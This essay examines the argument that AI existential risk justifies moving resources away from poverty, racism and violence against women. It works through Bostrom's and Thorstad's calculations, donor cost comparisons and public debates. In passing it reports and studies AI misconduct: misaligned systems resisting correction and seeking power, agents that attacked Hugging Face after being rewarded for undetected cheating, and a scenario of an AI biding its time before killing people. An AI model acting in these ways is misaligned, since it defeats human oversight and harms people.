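# Existential risk from artificial intelligence as a reason to reprioritise traditional human concerns

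## What the argument says and which concerns it would displace

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that AI systems will cause human extinction or permanently and drastically damage humanity's future. According to the reprioritisation argument, this possibility is a reason to move attention, money and effort from older human concerns, such as poverty, racism and violence against women, to making AI safe. Philosophers worked out the argument's main steps in the early 2000s. Donors and government officials have since acted on versions of it, often despite objections from people who work on the older concerns.

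### Existential risk, and how AI might bring it about

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The second half of the definition covers outcomes other than extinction. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, gives examples in which people survive: a nuclear war leaves a small population at subsistence level and advanced civilisation never returns, or a totalitarian regime uses new technology to take permanent control of the world. However, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, found that debates about AI focus mostly on extinction, and they use the term only in that sense.

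The definition also excludes disasters from which humanity could eventually recover, such as a Nazi-style Reich that lasted ten years. Bostrom calls such an event extremely horrible and grants that it could be the end for persecuted ethnic groups. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, objects that genocide is by definition not an existential risk under this scheme. Anyone who ranks problems by whether they are existential has therefore ranked genocide lower before looking at any evidence about AI.

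Writers on the subject describe two main routes from AI to catastrophe. One is misuse or accident. For example, AI could help a small group make a biological weapon that only experts could make before. The other is loss of control, which *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. The fear is that an AI could be misaligned, meaning that its aims or conduct don't match what its makers or users intend. A misaligned system might resist correction, because almost any goal is easier to reach for a system that stays switched on and has plenty of resources. If it were also a superintelligence, an AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly every field, people might be unable to stop it. Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for loss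 of control but were improving in relevant areas. They used evidence published before December 2025, which is old for this field.

### The concerns on the other side

The older concerns fall roughly into three groups. Social concerns are about how people share wealth, rights and safety, and include poverty and racial discrimination. AI could make some of them worse. Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that AI's effect on economic growth may be more than twice as large in advanced economies as in low-income countries. Gender concerns include violence against women and its newer forms, such as AI-generated sexual images of real people made without their consent. Epistemic concerns are about what people can know, whom they trust, and who is believed. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which people who wrote with a chatbot's help shifted their opinions towards those the chatbot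 suggested.

The groups overlap. If a woman reports a fake sexual image of herself and the police don't believe her, her complaint is about both gender and knowledge.

Nearly all these problems are older than AI, but existing AI systems now add to them, and these added harms are usually called present harms. The argument can therefore displace concerns outside AI policy or within it. A donor might move money from malaria treatment to AI safety, for example, or an official might stop working on algorithmic discrimination to study extinction risk. The International AI Safety Report made a mild version of the second change. Its 2025 edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impacts, but the 2026 edition concentrates on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities and leaves those broader matters to other bodies, including a United Nations panel.

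### The argument, step by step

Set out as premises and a conclusion, the reprioritisation argument runs roughly like this:

1. There is a real chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, perhaps soon.
2. Such a catastrophe would be far worse than the continuation of any of the older problems.
3. People can lower the chance of it by working on AI risk now.
4. Attention, money and effort are limited, so whatever goes to AI risk comes from something else.
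5. The next unit of attention, money or effort does more good on AI risk than on the older concerns.
6. People should use what they have where it does the most good.

Conclusion: people should move attention, money or effort from the older concerns to AI risk.

This reasoning relies on expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. An unlikely outcome can dominate the sum if it is bad enough. Greaves notes that existential catastrophes are so large that even a tiny reduction in their probability could plausibly have very high expected value, and Bostrom quantified this idea in 2003. The size of the loss depends partly on moral theory. If the goodness of the world is the total welfare of everyone who ever lives, early extinction is an enormous loss because it prevents all the lives that would have followed. Greaves points out that this conclusion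 is less clear on theories in which only effects on particular people matter, or in which relieving suffering has strong priority over adding happiness.

Even if the first three premises are true, they describe the whole problem, while premise 5 is about how much good a little more work on it would do. Economists call the good done by the next unit of money, time or attention its marginal value. Suppose a donor has £10,000 and two problems to choose between. A disease will kill a million people unless someone finds a cure, hundreds of laboratories are already looking, and the donor's money would raise the chance of success by one in a million. A polluted well will kill five people unless someone fits a filter, which costs £10,000. The disease is the larger problem by a factor of 200,000, but the gift would save one life in expectation if it went to the laboratories (a million lives times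 one in a million) and five if it went to the well. The larger problem can therefore be the worse use of the next pound, but it can also be the better one. If the gift raised the chance of a cure by one in 100,000, it would save ten lives in expectation, and the donor should give it to the laboratories.

*Do short AI timelines demand short Giving timelines?*, a forum post about when donors should give their money, describes an odd consequence of this. Someone who puts the chance of extinction through AI at 99 per cent or more could still fund alignment research or attempts at a worldwide halt. But they could also accept that extinction is coming and give to charities that help people now. Those charities would look rather good, because there would be no long future for other donations to improve. The case for moving the donor's money is then weaker, even though Premise 1 is as strong as it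 can be.

The effect on other concerns also depends on whether the argument is meant to shift money, careers or public attention. A foundation with a fixed budget that spends more on AI risk has less for other causes, and an engineer who works on it full time cannot hold another full-time job. Public attention is less strictly limited, since a scare about extinction may draw readers to other stories about AI as well as away from them. Newspapers can also print more warnings without any change in health budgets. A career that is a good choice for one person may be a bad one for everybody, because the first hundred people to enter a neglected field may each do a great deal of good there, while the hundred-thousandth may do almost none.

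### Outweighing and undercutting

People who reach this conclusion are making one of two claims, which need different evidence. The first, outweighing, is that other work keeps its value but work on AI risk is worth more. The second, undercutting, is that AI will make the other work pointless. The premises above express the first claim.

A bed net protects a child from malaria for about three years. Someone who thinks AI risk outweighs malaria agrees that the net will work as well as ever, but holds that the same money would do more good elsewhere. Someone who thinks AI undercuts malaria work expects the net to stop mattering, which would be right only if AI changed the child's prospects within those three years.

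In *Do short AI timelines make other cause areas useless*, Rethink Priorities (2025) separates the two claims and distinguishes three versions of undercutting. On the hopeful version, aligned superintelligence will soon solve the problem anyway, so human work on it is wasted. On the grim version, misaligned AI will kill everyone or worse, and no present problem will matter. On the planning version, AI will change the world so much that today's plans will be obsolete, so it is sensible to save resources until the situation is clearer. All three assume that the AI transition is a bottleneck, meaning that the value of the future depends on how the transition goes and that work on other problems has no significant effect of its own on what comes after. If so, the only useful thing to do is to make the transition go well. If only direct work on AI can do that, then nothing else is worth doing.

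Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, rejects that conclusion, but it argues only against undercutting. One reader commented on the essay that this hardly matters if AI is nearly always the more important cause, because a project can keep all its value and still be worth less than work on AI. Another reader proposed an intermediate position, that AI reduces the expected value of other work by perhaps 50 to 90 per cent. The organisation's team accepted that AI could reduce the value of many projects by this much, but added that it could also make some more valuable. For example, controls on the ingredients of biological weapons are worth more if AI spreads the knowledge of how to use them.

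### Four kinds of reply

Some critics deny that the risk is large enough, or well enough understood, to carry the argument. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, examines a case for AI catastrophe by 2070 that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith built from six claims:

- it will become possible and affordable to build powerful AI systems that act on their own;
- there will be strong incentives to build them;
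- aligned systems will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy;
- some misaligned systems will seek power over humans;
- this will grow until humanity as a whole has lost power;
- that loss will be an existential catastrophe.

Thorstad concentrates on the step to power-seeking. Money would help with many of Thorstad's goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank, even with no chance of being caught, because other people's welfare and the rule of law also matter. Similarly, an AI system might find power useful without pursuing it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Thorstad also asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, whether it would give everyone tumours in order to cure cancer faster, and it refused with sensible reasons. A chatbot's answer about what it would do is weak evidence of how a more capable system would act, but most of Thorstad's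 case does not depend on it. Thorstad concludes that if these doubts are sound, work on poverty, global health and climate change may become relatively more attractive.

Another sceptic, Oren Etzioni, the founding chief executive of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, told the reporters Broad and Metz, in *AI could possibly end humanity*, that an escaped virus worries him far more than an escaped AI. In *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of how people reason about AI risk, two speakers object instead that it is invalid to assign the catastrophe any probability at all. If they are right, the expected value of reducing the risk cannot be calculated. Effective Altruism Concepts' *Existential risks*, a reference page on ideas from effective altruism, a movement whose members try to find where money and effort do the most good, describes a more modest objection. It holds that the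 risks matter in principle but are so unlikely and so poorly understood that an extra pound would do more good elsewhere.

Swoboda and colleagues reply instead that the two sets of concerns do not always compete for attention and resources, and that worry about extinction can strengthen the case for regulating AI now. They accept that there are some trade-offs. For example, removing bias from training data may do nothing about the catastrophic scenarios.

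This reply also counts against the distraction argument, which makes the opposite claim, that talk of extinction draws attention and resources away from harms AI already causes. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) calls the result "deferred justice", because marginalised groups must wait for fairness until the speculative dangers are resolved. Both the distraction argument and the case for putting AI first depend on attention and resources being scarce.

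Others accept that a safe outcome with AI comes first, but say that the older concerns are instrumentally important, meaning that they help to secure that outcome. Rethink Priorities suggests that preparing for pandemics builds habits of international cooperation that would be needed in an AI crisis and, more speculatively, that progress on climate or access to resources could ease tensions between countries. Anyone who argues this way has to show that the particular work does make AI safer, and by enough to compete with direct work on AI. On this view, funding for a literacy programme or a women's refuge would be justified only to the extent that it made AI safer.

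The remaining reply is that the older concerns matter for their own sake, whether or not addressing them lowers any other risk. A woman with a violent partner has a claim to protection that does not depend on how her safety affects AI risk. This reply weakens the grim version of undercutting because, as Rethink Priorities observes, if nine futures in ten escape catastrophe, work on health and welfare will still have been important in those nine. It does not by itself answer outweighing, since something can matter for its own sake and still matter less than something else. To answer outweighing, a critic could add a claim that Effective Altruism Concepts records, that people have a special responsibility to those now alive that they do not have to people not yet born. A critic could also reject premise 6 and hold that people may not trade what they owe each other as a matter of justice for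 a better expected total.

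## Nick Bostrom's calculation for putting extinction risk first

The second premise of the reprioritisation argument is that an existential catastrophe would be far worse than the continuation of any older problem. Nick Bostrom quantified this claim in two papers, ten years apart. The earlier paper is mainly about how fast humanity should develop technology and mentions poverty and disease only briefly. In the later paper, he says what the numbers imply for other good causes.

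### Speed against safety

Stars give off energy that nobody uses, and a civilisation that had settled other star systems could use it to support enormous numbers of people. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, treats every delay in reaching that point as a loss of potential lives. He estimates the loss for the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that contains our own, by assuming that it has 10¹³ stars (ten trillion) with ten billion people living around each. That makes 10²³ people at a time. If each of them lives for a century, a century's delay means the loss of 10²³ potential lives. A century has about three billion seconds, so each second of delay means the loss of about 3 × 10¹³ lives, which Bostrom gives as "over ten trillion".

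Bostrom's larger estimate is for simulated people. He assumes that a computer built around a star could perform 10⁴² operations a second and that a human mind needs 10¹⁷, so the supercluster could run 10³⁸ minds at once. He puts the loss at about 10²⁹ lives a second. Dividing 10³⁸ by the number of seconds in a century gives 3 × 10²⁸, about a third of his figure, but he says the exact numbers don't matter as long as they are huge.

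Bostrom concludes that safety matters far more than speed, because galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay that people could cause or prevent would last for years or decades. One per cent of a billion years is ten million years, so raising the chance of reaching that future by one percentage point is worth at least as much as reaching it ten million years sooner. He writes that for a standard utilitarian, who wants to maximise total welfare, reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four".

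In the last, less sweeping part of the paper, Bostrom considers people who care only about those who are alive now or will be born anyway, and who see no loss if others never exist. He first supposes that nobody now alive will live to see the galaxy settled. Extinction would then take an average of 40 years from each of the six billion people alive in 2003, or 240 billion years of life in all. Bostrom places this loss in the same range as world poverty, hunger and disease, and calls reducing the risk very important but "not completely dominating". Such a person should then work on whichever problem they could contribute to most, which is again a question of marginal value.

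Bostrom then argues that some people now alive might live long enough to benefit if medicine learned to halt ageing. He thinks putting the chance below about 1 per cent would be overconfident. The stakes could then be astronomical for present people too, but they would also have a strong reason to hurry, because anyone who died of old age first would not benefit. The simple rule of putting safety before everything else therefore depends on counting people who don't yet exist.

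### Ten million billion lives

Bostrom, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), gives the calculation in its best-known form. He leaves the stars aside and supposes that Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can support a billion people at a time. That makes 10¹⁸ years of human life, or 10¹⁶ lives of a hundred years each. Now suppose that somebody lowers the chance of an existential catastrophe by one millionth of one percentage point. One percentage point is 10⁻², and a millionth of it is 10⁻⁸. The expected gain is:

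10¹⁶ lives × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives

This is a hundred million lives, and it matches Bostrom's own wording, a hundred times the value of a million lives.

Bostrom's second example contains an error. He takes the future to hold 10⁵² lives, mostly simulated, and allows only a 1 per cent chance that this estimate is right. He then supposes that the risk falls by one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻²⁰. Multiplying the three numbers gives 10³⁰ expected lives. Bostrom gives a hundred billion times a billion, or 10²⁰, which is too low by a factor of ten billion. The error does not change the conclusion, because either number is vastly larger than the number of people a hospital or a refuge could help.

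Bostrom writes that one might argue that even the tiniest cut in existential risk is worth more than any "ordinary" good, such as definitely saving a billion lives. His rule of thumb, maxipok, is to maximise the probability of an outcome without existential catastrophe. He thinks unrestricted altruism is too scarce for us to "fritter it away on a plethora of feel-good projects of suboptimal efficacy". He doesn't name these projects, but if saving a billion lives is an ordinary good, then so are malaria control and work against domestic violence.

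This is the purest form of outweighing, since the billion lives keep all their value and are still outweighed. But Bostrom says that maxipok is not an absolute principle, that there are moral ends besides preventing catastrophe, and that the rule is for people acting out of impersonal concern for humankind as a whole. A foundation that can spend its money anywhere fits that description quite well, but a woman helping her sister leave a violent husband doesn't, and neither does a police force with a legal duty to investigate assaults.

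Neither paper estimates what it would cost to reduce extinction risk. Bostrom assumes the reduction of 10⁻⁸ in his example and doesn't say who would achieve it. His calculation thus shows the size of the problem, but a donor still needs to know how much the next million dollars would reduce the risk.

### Counting only people now alive

The argument for spending more on catastrophic risk can also be made without counting future generations. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley apply the cost-benefit method that American agencies already use for road safety and pollution. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people, and they consider nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI. Relying mostly on estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord, they put the combined risk at 17 per cent or more over a century, or about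 1.85 per cent over a decade. On these estimates, an American has about a 1 per cent chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

They propose a ten-year programme that costs less than $400 billion and, in their judgement, lowers the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. The rest is arithmetic:

- If a catastrophe kills five people in nine, a cut of 0.1 points lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 points.
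- Across 330 million Americans, this saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
- At $7 million a life, the lowest figure that the US Department of Transportation uses, the benefit is $1.27 trillion.
- Discounted at 7 per cent a year for ten years, the benefit is $646 billion, of which about $517 billion goes to Americans alive today.

The benefit exceeds the cost, and the arithmetic is correct, but the 0.1-percentage-point cut in the risk of catastrophe is much less certain. Shulman and Thornley ask the reader to imagine a great many worlds like ours and claim that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. They find this plausible and call it a low bar, but they don't derive it from evidence about particular projects. The result is also only partly about AI. AI safety and governance gets at most $10 billion of the roughly $320 billion they itemise, and nearly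 all the rest goes on defence against pandemics.

A programme can also pass this test and still be a poor choice for a donor. At $400 billion for 181,500 lives, the programme costs about $2.2 million per American life. Counting the whole world is fairer, and a cut of 0.1 points in the chance of five billion deaths saves five million lives at $80,000 each. Shulman and Thornley think a cut of 0.5 points is more likely, which would bring the cost down to $16,000. That is far less than the American government pays to prevent a death on the road. But *Our Top Charities*, a list from the charity evaluator GiveWell, puts the cost of saving a life between $3,500, for vitamin A supplements, and $5,500, for bed nets. So even if governments should spend far more on preventing catastrophes, it does not follow that donors should take the money from malaria.

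Whether a donor should fund AI safety or bed nets depends on how much the money would lower the risk of extinction. Suppose that $1 billion spent on AI safety lowers the chance of human extinction by 0.001 percentage points, or one in 100,000. With 8.2 billion people alive, that saves 82,000 lives in expectation, at about $12,000 each, and the donor should buy bed nets. If the same money lowers the risk ten times as much, it saves 820,000 lives at about $1,200 each, and the donor should fund AI safety. The two uses are equally good at a reduction of between 0.0022 and 0.0035 percentage points, depending on which of GiveWell's charities is the alternative.

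Nobody can measure the effect of AI safety spending that finely. Even an honest estimate might be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, and some safety work could make things worse. Thorstad mentions a similar risk with asteroids, where technology that can push one away from Earth can also push one towards it. Some people who worry a great deal about extinction therefore oppose developing it.

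GiveWell's figures are estimates too. GiveWell (2017) warns of their "many limitations" and also considers a charity's track record and the strength of the evidence. Even so, many high-quality studies show that bed nets save children's lives, while no trial could test whether a grant prevented extinction.

### Thorstad's objection

Bostrom's sum is so large because he assumes that humanity, if it avoids catastrophe, will last for a billion years. Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* (2023) questions this assumption without disputing that future people count. In its basic model, which comes from Ord, each century that humanity survives is worth v, every century carries the same risk r of extinction, and nothing of value happens after extinction.

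The chance of surviving the first century is 1 − r, the chance of surviving the first two is (1 − r)², and so on. The expected value of the future is therefore:

V = v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

If the risk of extinction is 20 per cent a century, the future is worth 4v, where v is the value of one century. Humanity could go on for ever, but at that risk people should expect only about four more centuries. If the risk is 0.1 per cent a century, the future is worth 999v.

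Now suppose that people cut this century's risk by a fraction f and can do nothing about later centuries. The chance of getting through this century rises by fr. Getting through it is worth v for the century itself plus V for everything afterwards, which comes to v/r. The gain is the rise in the chance multiplied by what survival is worth:

fr × v/r = fv

The gain does not depend on r, which cancels out. If r is 0.2, halving this century's risk raises the chance of survival from 0.8 to 0.9. Survival is worth 5v, so the total rises from 4v to 4.5v, a gain of half a century's value. Halving a risk of 2 per cent gains the same amount, and even removing this century's risk completely gains only v.

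In this model, a higher risk doesn't make the work more valuable, because someone who thinks humanity has a one in five chance of dying out every century must also think that it probably won't be around for long. Cutting the risk by a given number of percentage points is even worth less when the risk is higher. A cut of 0.1 points is worth 0.005v when the risk is 20 per cent and a hundred times as much when the risk is 0.2 per cent. Thorstad also lets later centuries be better than this one. If their value grows with the square of time, cutting a 20 per cent risk by a tenth is worth 4.5v, which is a lot but far less than 10¹⁶ lives.

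A century of human life is still an enormous thing. The invented grant of $1 billion shows how far the objection goes, if a century counts as 8.2 billion lives of a hundred years each:

| Which lives count | Expected lives saved | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|
| People alive now | 82,000 | about $12,000 |
| Present and future people, with a constant 20 per cent risk per century | 410,000 | about $2,400 |
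| 10¹⁶ future lives, all of which follow if humanity survives this century | 100 billion | 1 cent |

On Thorstad's assumptions, the price rises from one cent to $2,400. That is still lower than GiveWell's prices, though the comparison ignores any good later done by the children saved from malaria and their descendants. The objection removes the overwhelming advantage that Bostrom claimed, so AI safety has to compete with bed nets on cost-effectiveness. A donor who thinks the money would lower the risk by only a fifth as much as the calculation assumes should choose the nets.

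### If the danger passes

Many people who expect a high risk now don't expect it to stay high. The astronomer Carl Sagan described a "time of perils", in which a species can destroy itself but hasn't yet learned how to avoid doing so. If humanity survives this period, the risk falls and a very long future becomes likely.

The result changes a great deal if the risk later falls. Suppose that it is 20 per cent a century for two centuries and 0.1 per cent after that. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth 16v, against 0.1v if the danger never ends. (The text of *High risk, low reward* gives 160 centuries, but its table gives 16, and the formula agrees with the table.) If the later risk is 0.01 per cent, the gain is 160v. But the gain is this large only if the dangerous period is short. If the period lasts for twenty centuries, the same cut is worth at most 3v with either later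 risk, and if it lasts for fifty, 0.1v. Thorstad compares someone with a 20 per cent chance of dying on each day of a weekend, who should spend heavily on staying alive, with someone who faces those odds every day for a year. The second person will almost certainly die anyway and would do better to enjoy the time.

Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall so far so soon. If new technology made the present dangerous, later technology could be more dangerous still. Better institutions would help, but probably not by enough. For example, a single world government would protect only twenty times as many people as a country with 5 per cent of the world's population, and fewer than seven times as many as India or China. The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner has a model in which richer societies spend more on safety until the risk approaches zero. Thorstad calls this one of the best arguments available,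 but objects that consumption drives the danger in the model, whereas the people most worried about extinction blame technology.

Thorstad mentions only in a footnote the argument that AI itself might end the dangerous period, perhaps by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity that could manage every other risk. He leaves it aside as too complicated for one paper, but it is the argument that matters most for AI risk. Someone who thinks a misaligned superintelligence could kill everyone will often think that an aligned one could prevent pandemics and nuclear wars. If the danger ends within this century and the later risk is 0.1 per cent, a 10 per cent cut is worth about 20v. So the objection has less force against people who expect superintelligence soon than against people who worry about extinction in general. However, permanent control by a single entity is close to the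 lasting global dictatorship that Greaves counts as an existential catastrophe.

Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, raises a related objection to the 10⁻⁸ cut in risk. Bostrom needs this to be a cut in the risk over the whole billion years, or ten million centuries. If every century is equally risky, humanity has at least a 10⁻⁸ chance of lasting that long only if the risk per century is below about two in a million. (The paper gives 1.6 in a million, but solving the equation gives 1.8.) Starting from a risk of 20 per cent per century, humanity would have to make every century about a hundred thousand times safer, so the cut would be far harder to achieve than it sounds.

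*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad on an online forum, quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who thinks it is overconfident to give a very high or very low probability that humanity will last a billion years. If humanity, having survived this century, had a one in ten chance of surviving all later ones, cutting this century's risk by 10⁻⁸ would save ten million lives in expectation. That is a tenth of Bostrom's figure but still very large. Most of the disagreement is therefore about how dangerous the distant future will be, and neither side has much evidence on this.

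### Small chances of enormous gains

One can also accept all the arithmetic but reject the rule of choosing whatever has the highest expected value. In Bostrom's second example, cutting the risk by 10⁻²⁰ is worth more than saving a billion people for certain. Philosophers call this kind of conclusion fanaticism, because a tiny chance of a vast gain overrides everything else. The rule also sets no minimum probability, so a project with a chance a million times smaller would win if its promoters could describe a future more than a million times larger.

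Shulman and Thornley also worry about extinction, but they think Bostrom's kind of argument proves too much. A government that followed it would impose extreme sacrifices on its own citizens for tiny cuts in risk. It might build sealed underground colonies and pay scientists large salaries to stay out of dangerous fields. To pay for this, it might cut pensions, many kinds of medical care, and funding for parks, art and sport. No democratic government could sustain such a policy. They conclude that people who care about the long-term future should ask governments only for what ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports.

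Defenders of work on AI risk can answer that they don't rely on minute probabilities, because they think the chance of catastrophe is 5 or 10 per cent or more. That is true of the problem as a whole, but the donor's own chance of making a difference is much smaller. The hypothetical $1 billion has a 1 in 100,000 chance of affecting whether humanity survives. Spent on bed nets, it would almost certainly save many children, about 180,000 by GiveWell's estimate of the cost of saving a life.

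Ignoring all small chances would be a mistake too. A smoke alarm almost never saves its owner, yet people sensibly buy them, and the American government adds up small reductions in risk across millions of citizens when it values a safety rule. But among millions of smoke alarms some will certainly save somebody, whereas with an extinction risk either everyone survives or nobody does. A donor who wants to be fairly sure of having helped someone therefore has a reason to prefer bed nets, even if the expected number of lives saved is the same. Some philosophers go further and object on moral grounds to adding up small chances across many people at all.

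### How likely is an AI catastrophe?

Bostrom wrote in 2013 that people who had studied the question typically put existential risk from all sources this century at 10 to 20 per cent. He added that such estimates depended heavily on subjective judgement. Shulman and Thornley collect estimates for AI alone. Ord puts the risk at 10 per cent over a century, based on a 50 per cent chance of human-level AI and a 20 per cent chance of existential catastrophe if it arrives. Joe Carlsmith, whose six-step argument Thorstad criticised, puts the risk above 10 per cent by 2070. In a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers, the median answer was a 5 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or permanent and severe disempowerment.

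Those researchers answered before the release of ChatGPT, so their estimate is old for this field. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander has since given a much higher one. He puts the probability that AI wipes out humanity at between one in five and one in three, according to the psychologist Steven Pinker in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026).

No catastrophe of this kind has ever happened, so these probabilities can't come from counting past cases, as the probability of dying in a car accident does. Shulman and Thornley instead use near-misses, trends and published guesses, and they admit that the estimates for AI are the most speculative. They also mention an earlier survey in which machine-learning researchers gave implausibly different answers when the wording of a question changed slightly. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have argued that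 probabilities of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to inform policy.

For choosing between causes, the exact level of risk matters less than the attention it gets suggests. If only present people count, lowering the risk from 5 per cent to 4.999 per cent saves as many lives as lowering it from 33 per cent to 32.999 per cent. A donor needs to know how much the money would reduce the risk, which surveys of the risk level don't measure. But the level does limit what anyone can achieve. If the risk were one in 100,000, removing it completely would save only 82,000 lives in expectation. A sceptic who could show that the risk was that low would have a strong argument against spending billions on it. Showing that nobody knows the risk is a much weaker argument, because the risk could then be higher than the usual estimates as well as lower.

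A November 2026 essay in the Breakthrough Journal argues that the debate about AI has concentrated too much on extinction. Its two writers have spent their careers separating real environmental dangers from apocalyptic claims, and they say they have no special knowledge of AI. They accept that AI could help governments, terrorists or criminals do terrible damage, but they distrust p(doom), the field's term for a person's estimate of the probability that AI will end in disaster. They discuss a 2025 study by the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, which ruled out extinction through nuclear war because there aren't enough usable warheads. Such a war could still kill hundreds of millions of people, perhaps billions. The same study found it plausible that AI could cause extinction by secretly producing powerful greenhouse gases. The writers reasonably ask why an AI that could take over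 factories to make those gases couldn't also make more warheads.

If the essay is right that the realistic disasters are catastrophic but not existential, Bostrom's calculation no longer applies, because humanity would recover and most of the 10¹⁶ lives would still follow. The calculation for present people still applies, but with fewer lives at stake. If the worst realistic disaster killed 500 million people, the hypothetical grant would save 5,000 lives in expectation, at $200,000 each. Smaller disasters may also be more likely and easier to prevent, which would lower the cost per life.

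The essay is less convincing when it plays down recent incidents. It finds no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment in commercially released models with reasonable safeguards, and says that every prominent case involved models under test. In one of these cases, in July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By the essay's own account, training had rewarded undetected cheating, OpenAI had switched off its standard safeguards, and the agents were in a poorly secured test environment. These facts explain the attack, but they also show that a leading company can make several such mistakes at once, and that a model can do harm outside the laboratory without being commercially released.

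### Alexander and Pinker

The best-known argument about these probabilities in autumn 2026 began on social media. Alexander, annoyed by some of Pinker's posts, challenged him to a public debate with money at stake. Pinker refused, saying that competitive debates are a poor way to find the truth, and explained in an open letter in September why he doubted an AI catastrophe. Alexander answered with his own letter, and Pinker replied at length in November.

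Pinker's first argument is that people who fear superintelligence treat intelligence as a single quantity, which rises from animals to humans to machines and ends in omniscience. He thinks any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and that its knowledge is limited because it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment.

Alexander replies that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, even if intelligence is hard to define. He cites research by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto in which a single factor explains about 80 per cent of the variation in AI systems' scores on a wide range of tests. He also says that Pinker has been predicting the end of progress since 2019. In 2022 the two disagreed about whether larger models would overcome simple errors, such as failing to add one trophy to two, and the next model did the sum easily.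 Alexander accepts that progress will stop somewhere, but sees no good reason to expect it to stop just short of human ability. He compares Pinker's argument to a spoof paper that claimed to prove machines can never be larger than humans because size has several dimensions, even though a cruise ship is larger than a person.

Alexander has the stronger argument on whether AI will keep improving, since the models since 2019 have done what he expected. But Pinker's point about experiments doesn't depend on intelligence being many separate things. A system could come top in every test and still need months of laboratory work to find out whether a new virus spreads between people. Such delays affect how quickly an AI could gain the power to kill everyone, and how much warning there would be. High test scores also don't show what a system will try to do. Alexander's reply therefore supports the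 first of Carlsmith's six claims, that powerful AI will become possible, but a probability of one in three also depends on the later claims about misaligned systems seeking and taking power.

Alexander also helped to write *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, and Pinker opens his November reply with its darker ending. In that ending, an AI cures most diseases and ends poverty while it waits for its chance, then kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in mid-2030. If a donor knew this would happen, many long-term projects against disease and poverty would be pointless, because the AI would solve those problems itself and then almost nobody would be left to benefit. But a bed net bought in 2026 would still protect a child for most of the child's remaining life.

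## Public calls to put AI first, from the 2023 extinction statement to 2026

Until 2023, the case for putting extinction risk first came mostly from philosophers and a fairly small group of donors. That spring, a few months after ChatGPT's release, researchers and company heads began signing open letters about the dangers of AI. Other researchers objected that the letters overlooked people AI was already harming. By November 2026, members of the US Congress were calling for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence.

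### The pause letter

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The letter called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. If the laboratories didn't agree quickly, it said, governments should impose a moratorium.

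"Pause Giant AI Experiments" raised very different kinds of worry, asking whether we should let machines flood the media with propaganda and take all the jobs, and whether we should build minds that might outnumber and replace us. Its demands were just as mixed: outside audits of powerful systems, public money for technical safety research, watermarks on synthetic media, legal liability for harm caused by AI, and institutions able to cope with economic disruption. The only thing it asked anyone to give up was the training of the largest models.

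To show that AI could pose profound risks, they cited a list of research that began with "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. A stochastic parrot is a system that strings likely words together without understanding them. Gebru said on the podcast Reimagining the Internet that the paper starts with the environmental harm from large language models, which often falls on people who get little benefit from them. It then covers the prejudices that the models pick up from internet text. Gebru lost her job as co-head of Google's ethical AI team in a dispute over the paper. She says Google fired her, but Google says she resigned.

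Mitchell and her co-authors did not want their paper used in this way. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell complained that the letter promoted priorities that suited the institute's supporters. She added, "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

Gebru and her co-authors published a joint reply through the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which she founded after leaving Google. They name three present harms that they say the letter ignores: the exploitation of workers and theft of data, the spread of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands (DAIR, 2023). They want companies to disclose their training data and answer for what their products do. They also object to talk of "powerful digital minds", because it makes the machine seem responsible for what its builders have done.

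The charge that the letter addresses none of these harms goes too far, because its signatories asked about propaganda and called for watermarks, which DAIR's authors say they had proposed in 2021. But the charge is fair about workers. The signatories worried about jobs that AI might abolish and didn't mention the people who already do grim, badly paid work to make AI usable. Rolling Stone India's *These Women Tried to Warn Us About AI* (2023) describes content moderators in Kenya, some of whom took home as little as $1.32 an hour. They reported severe anxiety and depression after reviewing scenes of murder and child sexual abuse so that ChatGPT could learn what to avoid.

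The signatories wrote that society had paused other technologies with "potentially catastrophic" effects, and a footnote that caused particular offence listed human cloning and eugenics as examples. DAIR pointed out that eugenics is a real practice that has harmed people since the nineteenth century.
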